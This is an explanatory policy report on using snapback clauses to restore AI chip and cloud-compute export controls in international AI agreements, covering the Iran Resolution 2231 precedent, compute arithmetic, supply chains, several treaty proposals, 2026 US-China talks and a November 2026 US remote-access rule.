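# Restoring chip and compute export controls as a snapback clause in AI agreements

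## Snapback clauses, export controls and AI compute

A snapback clause in an agreement restores suspended restrictions after a breach unless someone acts to prevent it. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would give states access to advanced chips, cloud computing or AI models if they accept limits on AI development. Most of the restrictions involved are export controls, laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. The supplier (the state or coalition that grants access) would relax its controls for a recipient that accepts the limits, and the controls would return if the recipient broke those limits.

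The working model for a snapback clause is United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231, which put the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran into effect. The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions, but any state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then apply again after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that decision, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, so a single veto could ensure that the sanctions returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

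### What the default changes

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, breaks a snapback clause into three parts: who may trigger it, what standard that party must apply, and how long the restrictions take to return. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could trigger the clause if it believed another had significantly failed to perform, and the restrictions would return after thirty days. The deal also required a dispute procedure first, which made the real minimum about 65 days. Drafters of an AI agreement could choose different terms, such as giving the trigger to an inspectorate instead of a government, or requiring a particular kind of evidence.

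With ordinary sanctions, nothing happens after a breach until enough governments agree to impose them, so delay and deadlock help the violator. According to Galbraith, the states most worried about Iran insisted on snapback because they could not be sure that the UN Security Council would have the votes for new sanctions when they needed them.

Expelling a state from an agreement takes away its benefits but also releases it from its obligations, including inspections. That makes little sense if the agreement was meant to limit what the state builds. A snapback clause can withdraw the state's access to chips while keeping the limits in force, at least formally.

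The closest alternative to a snapback clause is a discretionary threat, where a supplier warns that it may cut off access. The supplier then has to decide whether to do so after the breach, while its chip companies are losing sales and its diplomats are asking for more time. A snapback clause settles much of this decision in advance, though how much depends on the trigger. Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), some three years after the United States left the deal. The European letter that triggered the automatic return of sanctions came four and a half years after Iran stopped, and the decision to send it was as discretionary as any other threat.

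A default also applies only to the steps that the drafters make automatic. The return of UN sanctions on Iran, which are still in effect, also revived the mandate of a panel of experts to monitor them. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the panel had no members for the following year because the Security Council must appoint them by consensus and could not agree. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Both governments, along with Iran, regard the whole snapback as void. An AI agreement could restore its chip controls automatically and still have no inspectors to monitor them, if the parties had to agree on each inspector.

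### Export controls and licences

Export control law already has a default that suits a snapback clause. An exporter may not ship a listed item to a restricted destination without an export licence from the government. In the United States, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and states what it wants to sell, to whom and for what use. The bureau can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions such as a ban on resale. It can also revoke a licence it has granted.

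American export controls cover AI chips above set performance thresholds, as well as chipmaking equipment. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules assume a government can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and notice when a shipment passes through a third country to someone else. They also assume it can stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Revoking a licence stops future shipments but does not disable chips already delivered.

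### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most of that work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, so an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time. "Compute" means either the computing capacity available for AI or the amount of calculation a task uses.

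To train a model, a developer feeds it a very large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it again.

The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the rule of thumb in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training it takes about 6, leaving aside some smaller terms. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

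- Training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, once.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP, every time someone asks.

The training run uses as much compute as thirty billion such answers, a number that popular services reach. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between running models and research and development, which includes training. A state that loses access to compute therefore loses some of its ability to serve existing users as well as to build new models.

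Training runs are measured in total FLOP and chips in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction they achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same utilisation, about 6,400 H100s could complete that training in 90 days.

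The 40% is an assumption, and published runs fall on both sides of it. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, reports 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP over 5,682 H100-hours, which works out at about 45%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, measured 5.58 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each H100, or 56%. The figure can be lower on newer hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300, which has more than twice the H100's peak, so each B300 delivered only slightly more useful arithmetic than an H100 does at 40%. An estimate that applies 40% to a fleet of new chips could be too high by a factor of two.

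States and companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares 8-bit speeds and counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. The two methods usually agree because the H100 and most of the chips compared with it are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed would wrongly double the count.

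Neither convention accounts for memory. An AI chip stores the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory next to the processor, and has to read them from there. The version of the H100 in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) can perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing an answer for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waiting by serving many users at once, but a chip with fast arithmetic and poor memory is still less useful than its H100-equivalent rating suggests.

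### The supply chain

Few firms can make these chips, and few can make the machines and memory that go into producing them.

| Step | What it involves | Who controls it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Drawing up the circuits | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Fabrication | Making the chips on silicon wafers | TSMC; SMIC for Huawei | Taiwan; China |
| Lithography | Machines that project circuit patterns onto the wafer | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Netherlands |
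| HBM | Making and stacking the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States |

Most chip designers own no factories. Nvidia, for example, sends its designs to TSMC, which makes the processors and joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC depends on ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest features on the chip. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to manage without them. HBM is a second bottleneck for Chinese producers.

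Belfield compares this chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three. Lithography and HBM still have that few. Design has the most firms, but American designers still need TSMC. A supplier country therefore has few firms to supervise, which makes these controls easier to restore than controls on a good that dozens of countries produce.

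However, the firms are under the jurisdiction of several governments. Washington has authority over Nvidia and Micron, but to restrict the rest of the supply chain it needs the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, or some legal authority over their companies. The controls also take effect at different speeds. A block on finished chips takes effect at the next delivery, while a block on lithography machines limits how many chips a state can make for itself in later years but does little to reduce its current computing power.

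### Stock and flow

Suppose a recipient owns 100,000 H100s and an agreement lets it import another 50,000 a year. If it breaks the limits and the export controls return, its flow of new chips drops to zero, but it keeps its stock of 100,000. Working together at 40% utilisation, those chips could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in about six days. They would not wear out soon, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years.

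The recipient loses its position relative to everyone else. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock tripled during that year. If it tripled again while the recipient's stock stayed the same, the recipient's share would fall by two-thirds in twelve months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

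How well a falling share of the world's chips works as a penalty depends on what the limits were for. It will quickly hurt a government that wants its companies to compete at the frontier. But if the other parties fear one dangerous training run, the share is the wrong measure. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world total, so their draft treaty would track down existing chips as well as new ones.

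Besides chips, an agreement could offer remote access or model weights. With remote access, the recipient rents computing time on chips in a data centre elsewhere and holds no hardware when the rental ends. Rented compute can support serious work, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A recipient that gets a copy of a model's weights, however, has the model for good, and the supplier can then withhold only newer versions and the chips to run them on.

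## Proposals to trade chip access for limits on AI

A snapback clause can only restore controls that an agreement has relaxed, so it has to be part of a deal that trades chip access for limits on AI. Four proposals describe such a deal. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) called on the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of states that would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), share its benefits and deny the hardware to states that refused. In the same year, Belfield outlined a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

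The more drastic draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, has also explained how the coalition could work with some states outside it.

| Proposal | What members get | What they accept | Who judges | After a breach |
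|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | AI models, computing capacity, technical help or cash | Safety rules for frontier AI; export controls against outsiders | A central organisation and fellow members | Possible expulsion and loss of hardware and software |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Imports of the best AI chips in large quantities | International safeguards; chip tracking | An International AI Agency | No chip imports until the state complies again |
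| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Supervised use of chips; purchases presumed approved | Caps on training; research bans; inspections | A technical body under a US-China council | Penalties at the council's choice |
| Coalition plan from MIRI | The same, plus use of the coalition's computing clusters | The same | The same | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizure or disabling of hardware |

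### What each side would give

O'Keefe would offer recipient states a choice of benefits, mostly services: subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building up local expertise, and cash. In return, each state would hold all frontier AI on its territory to common safety standards, enforce those standards by monitoring large compute providers, and help keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models away from states outside the group.

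O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. The benefits therefore have to be both useful to the recipient and robust to its defection, and O'Keefe thinks the whole scheme may depend on finding tools that achieve this. Some of the listed benefits are much easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can stop providing capacity in its own data centre, but it cannot recover cash that a government has spent or skills that the government's engineers have learned.

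Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would grant states access to the hardware itself. It is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). AI chips take the place of the nuclear material, and an International AI Agency takes the place of the IAEA. A state that wanted to import large quantities of the best chips would have to follow the agency's safeguards and keep track of the chips it received. Belfield suggests starting with a chip registry, which could at first use reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

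The agreement would cover very few products. Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A cut-off would therefore not affect a country's phones, cars and ordinary computers, which should make it easier for suppliers to approve. Belfield still expects it to hurt because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. The strength of the penalty depends heavily on whether that is true.

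Scher and colleagues propose much tighter limits. No party could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Parties would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because it would let smaller and smaller clusters produce the same model.

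A state that accepted all this could keep using its chips under supervision and buy more. Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to anyone else. Chipmaking equipment gets no presumption of approval even between parties, and both the United States and China must agree to each transfer. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. They worry about a state that joins, builds its own supply chain and then leaves.

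How much a state values imported chips also depends on the limits it has agreed to. In Belfield's scheme, a certified state can compete at the frontier, so losing its imports would set it back against its rivals. Under a halt, states would use new chips mainly to run existing models and train small ones. A state that broke the halt would lose less if its supply were cut off, and it would be racing against countries that had stopped.

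The coalition plan adds remote access, which the supplier can withdraw more easily. Members could use the coalition's own computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with monitoring costs. The plan would also ban imports of AI services developed outside the coalition, which could hurt a state that has plenty of chips but needs foreign customers.

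### Who would decide that a state had broken the limits

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, and instead proposes that a central organisation set standards for each member to write into its own law. The plan is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering and has its members assess one another. Experts from the central organisation would also carry out inspections, and powerful members would use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

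O'Keefe acknowledges that this works best where private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may go easy on a company it regards as a national champion, and it may be building frontier systems itself. In either case, the government that committed or tolerated a breach would hold the best evidence of it.

Belfield's proposed agency would gather information, monitor compliance and eventually audit data centres, but he treats full inspections as a distant goal. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. A young AI agency would have to rely more on reports from states and companies, perhaps with remote checks of how they used their chips. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China.

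The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. Any party can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. These steps are faster than the Iran deal's snapback, which required at least about 65 days, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's final decision.

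The procedure is also most likely to fail at that decision. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft lets an accused member vote. China and the United States could therefore each block a finding against itself, and a finding against a third country would need the agreement of both. In the Iran resolution a veto helped to restore the sanctions, whereas the draft's veto protects the violator, at least when the violator is China or the United States, the two states that matter most.

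Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Washington could therefore conclude without the Council's permission that China had broken the limits, but the Council would still need China's consent to impose a penalty.

### How near the proposals come to a snapback

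Chips for Peace does not clearly set out the three parts of a snapback clause that Galbraith identifies (trigger, standard and timing). O'Keefe writes that noncompliant states "would risk being expelled" and therefore losing access to frontier hardware and software. The essay does not say who could start an expulsion or when it would take effect. Inspections would also end with membership, even though the departing state might keep the shared compute and weights.

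Belfield's agreement has a more useful default, because no state may import the chips until the agency finds it compliant. A state that loses this status can regain it, since members can reassess it once it complies again. Whether the agreement contains a snapback depends on how long a finding of compliance lasts. If it expired every year, a state that shut out the auditors would lose its imports without anyone having to accuse it of a violation. If it lasted until the agency withdrew it, someone would have to make a case against the state and win, as with ordinary sanctions. Belfield's outline does not specify how long a finding lasts, though a sentence on expiry dates would settle this.

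The draft by Scher and colleagues appears to have no automatic penalty. Under Article XI, a Council that finds a violation "can" require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Parties may also take them on their own initiative if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, so the most severe response needs less agreement than some milder ones. Parties are supposed to try trade restrictions and sanctions first, except in emergencies.

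Other articles come closer to a snapback:

- **Deliveries.** The technical body must approve each chip transfer, and parties must give it at least 14 days' notice. Either Council member can veto the body's decisions. Read together, these rules would let Washington or Beijing stop shipments to a suspected violator without the other's consent. The veto is still a choice that a government has to make each time.
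- **Loss of verification.** If the technical body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how chips are being used, the chips "must be powered off" under Article VII. This applies without proof of a breach, so it would catch a state that obstructed its inspectors. However, a Council member could veto the judgement, and someone still has to switch off the machines.
- **Withdrawal.** A state must give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that year it has to send its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country, into custody that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

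The withdrawal terms address the problem O'Keefe raised because they cover chips the state already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The terms also depend on the cooperation of a government that has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a case where the consequences were not enough, since it left the NPT to continue its weapons programme and put up with the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options, including kill switches that each side could use on the other's clusters, chips that need renewed approval from several governments, and data centres in third countries. Their draft leaves these out to keep deterrence measures to a minimum.

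The draft does contain one rule with a default and a deadline. The head of the technical body can tighten the compute thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so inaction restores the looser rule. For chip sales, drafters could instead make inaction keep the stricter rule. A formal complaint from either Council member would turn the presumption of approval into a presumption of denial until both members voted to change it back. This would reproduce the main feature of the Iran resolution. It would also let either government cut off the other on a pretext, which the United States could withstand more easily than China because most of the chips come from American companies and their suppliers.

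### Objections to the bargain

Belfield expects critics to say of the Secure Chips Agreement what they say of the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Large importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent losing access. Belfield replies that American controls already affect the whole world market and have enough support in both parties to continue, so importers will face restrictions with or without an agreement. This is a fair reply to the claim that the agreement would make importers worse off, but it does not address the objection to a few countries deciding who may have the chips.

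O'Keefe takes the resentment more seriously, calling it understandable that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology fell short of their promises. O'Keefe proposes letting likely recipients say which benefits they want and involving them in the design from the beginning. Member states could also adopt procedures that restrain the most powerful among them from acting alone.

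Generous terms also have a practical purpose, since China may offer technology with fewer conditions. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If those partnerships come to include large numbers of chips, a state that lost access to American chips could turn to China as a supplier.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives Council seats only to the United States and China. These two governments can amend the agreement without the others, which can only make recommendations that the Council is free to ignore. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that American and Chinese participation is essential and that a small council can act quickly. They expect other governments to join once they understand the risks, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and economic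 sanctions where that is not enough. Much of their argument depends on this expectation, but a government that does not share their fear of superintelligence has little reason to accept a lesser role.

The proposals also disagree about China. Writing in 2024, Belfield granted that Beijing could see a Secure Chips Agreement as another hostile act, but argued that the controls then in place cut off all access to advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way to loosen them. Washington has since permitted some conditional sales of advanced chips to China, which weakens this argument because Beijing has less reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for access it can partly get without them. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Scher and colleagues would avoid antagonizing China by giving it equal standing with the United States, and they list the loss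 of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

Many people in Washington would think that too much to give up. Before the September 2026 summit between the American and Chinese leaders, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged President Trump to preserve American leverage on technology instead of trading strategic advantages for short-term stability. A snapback clause would partly answer this objection by letting the United States withdraw the concession if China broke the deal. But it would not recover the chips already delivered, so a sceptic could reasonably ask how much leverage the United States would still have.

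### The US-China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but none of the reported outcomes makes access to chips depend on a limit on AI. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with a more pragmatic approach to AI issues. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reported agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit* describes the main new trade institution, a Board of Trade, as a body for managing commerce in non-sensitive goods. That category is unlikely to include advanced AI chips.

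In September the United States explicitly excluded chips from its talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, so Washington was withholding the concession most likely to win a limit on AI. A Chinese state media readout listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

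Xi Jinping then went to Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and extend their trade truce by two months, according to an Associated Press account of both sides' official statements in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

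Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the new dialogue would cover the alert channel, methods for testing advanced models before release, and ways to keep human judgement in command. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to a limit on AI, and it concerns military use rather than the amount of compute used for training.

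Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China remained far from settling their differences over AI chips and export controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts named new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could strain relations after the summit.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration on responsible AI and moves on to secure channels between senior officials, confidential disclosures about important systems and advance notice of large training runs. Modest steps such as the incident channel would come early on this path, well before any trade of chip access for limits on AI.

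The two governments have recent experience with restrictions that return by default. In October 2025, China suspended some of its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many advanced products need. Stanciuc reports that the suspension was due to expire on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce. The restrictions would then return unless someone renewed the suspension, and neither side would have to prove a breach. The United States could likewise relax its chip controls for six months at a time, and China would have to satisfy Washington at each renewal that it was keeping to the limits.

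## How quickly chips, cloud compute and models can be taken back

A supplier that lets its chip licences lapse stops the next shipment, but what else it can take back depends on what it granted. The US government says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, bought servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips while also renting time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Washington cannot remove those servers by issuing an order. Cloud access is much easier to stop, and Washington has been trying to stop it since November 2026.

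### Chips on the recipient's territory

A supplier can disable an installed chip only if the maker built it to need renewed authorisation. Otherwise, the supplier can stop only new deliveries and what normally comes with a sale, such as spare parts, repairs and software support.

Losing these services harms an operator gradually. An operator with thousands of identical servers can strip the broken ones for parts. The drivers and libraries already on the machines keep running without Nvidia's permission, and much of the software that runs on top of them is open source, so local engineers can maintain it. The operator does lose security fixes and Nvidia's tuning for new kinds of model. The lack of spare networking equipment would probably do the most harm, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together and a failed link can hold up all of them.

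The supplier can limit its exposure by delivering in small batches. Take the recipient from earlier that imports 50,000 H100s a year. If they all arrive in January, it can break the agreement in February with a full year's supply in hand. With quarterly deliveries it would have 12,500. The United States already limits quantities in a similar way. It reviews some chip exports to China case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and the licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly stop at 75,000 chips per customer, as King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

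### Rented compute

A cloud provider can end a rental in minutes by cancelling the customer's credentials, but the customer may still have everything the hardware produced. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 750 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in ten minutes. A checkpoint (the saved state from which a training run can resume) is several times larger and would take an hour or two. A customer that copies a checkpoint to its own storage every day loses at most a day's work when the provider cuts it off, though it then has to find other chips to finish the run.

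Warning a cloud customer before cutting off its access weakens the penalty. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the 15,000 chips equal roughly 34,000 H100s. In 90 days they could perform about 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or half that at the lower utilisation reported for some newer hardware. That is between three and five training runs the size of GPT-4's. A state that expected to lose access in three months could use that time to do the training run the agreement was meant to prevent. An agreement could still give hospitals or businesses a grace period by keeping the service going for existing applications and stopping large training jobs on the first day.

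Contracts are another obstacle to taking back rented compute. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers to use much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia, which they have reserved for five to seven years. A provider that drops a paying tenant because a foreign government objects may owe damages, unless the contract allows it or the law requires it. An agreement that uses rented compute as its incentive therefore needs matching termination terms in the private contracts.

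The supplier must also be able to give orders to the provider, which is easiest when the provider is one of its own companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes how the largest American owners of AI chips, apart from Meta, rent part of their capacity to others. But Tencent's provider is Japanese, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The United States can pass laws that bind Amazon and Microsoft, but to enforce its orders at a data centre in Malaysia or Osaka, it needs the host government's help or some legal authority over the chips inside.

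### The American rule of November 2026

The United States did not use that hold until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad, even though it could not lawfully buy them.

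The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

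A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion.

The parts take effect at different times:

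- **19 November 2026:** The new licence requirements applied from publication. They also cover a data centre that already has its chips and only now begins to supply large amounts of compute to the listed companies.
- **Thirty days:** Some shipments already on their way can still arrive under the old rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
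- **17 February 2027:** Data centres that served such customers before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The rule's text gives the 90 days to data centres with existing Chinese customers, and this control applies wherever the data centre is located. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, and that the restricted data centres are inside the embargoed countries.

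An operator that carries on after the deadline without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The rule therefore affects existing customers only indirectly, by threatening the operator's supply of new chips and leaving it to decide whether its Chinese tenants are worth the loss. The threat should work on most cloud companies, because they need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. It would work less well on an operator with one large Chinese tenant, a long contract and no plans to expand. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which suggests that some operators may fight them.

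A data centre can still supply compute without a licence below a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), which agrees with the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need two years to repeat GPT-4's training run, but only 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rule is therefore a reasonable barrier to frontier training but would be a poor way to enforce a strict halt.

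The bureau adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, but a developer could still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centres. This would be awkward for training one large model but suitable for serving users. The exemption for recommender systems would require the operator to know what its tenant was running, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

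### What the rule shows about cloud access as a lever

Once the government decided to act, the legal process was very fast. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Because it was an interim final rule, it could take effect before the public comment period ended, which will be on 19 January 2027. The decision itself took much longer. Chinese companies had been openly renting restricted chips for years. The decision to use the Iran snapback was also slow. A clause with a fixed trigger would help most by speeding up this decision.

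The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the AI talks with China, and the rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Washington imposed a restriction that it could have offered to withhold in return for a limit on AI. It could still offer licences for remote access as a concession later, and the restriction would snap back when they expired.

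Companies began to act before the rule appeared. Early in November, Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their rentals had to go to customers outside China, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). Meanwhile, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity at European providers (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). The rule also covers Europe, so moving there would not avoid it. When the bureau released the text, Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

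The market also reacted before the 90 days were up. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Such a small fall suggests that other customers want the capacity. If so, a supplier gives up less by cutting off a rental customer than by refusing to sell chips, because it can rent the same chips to someone else.

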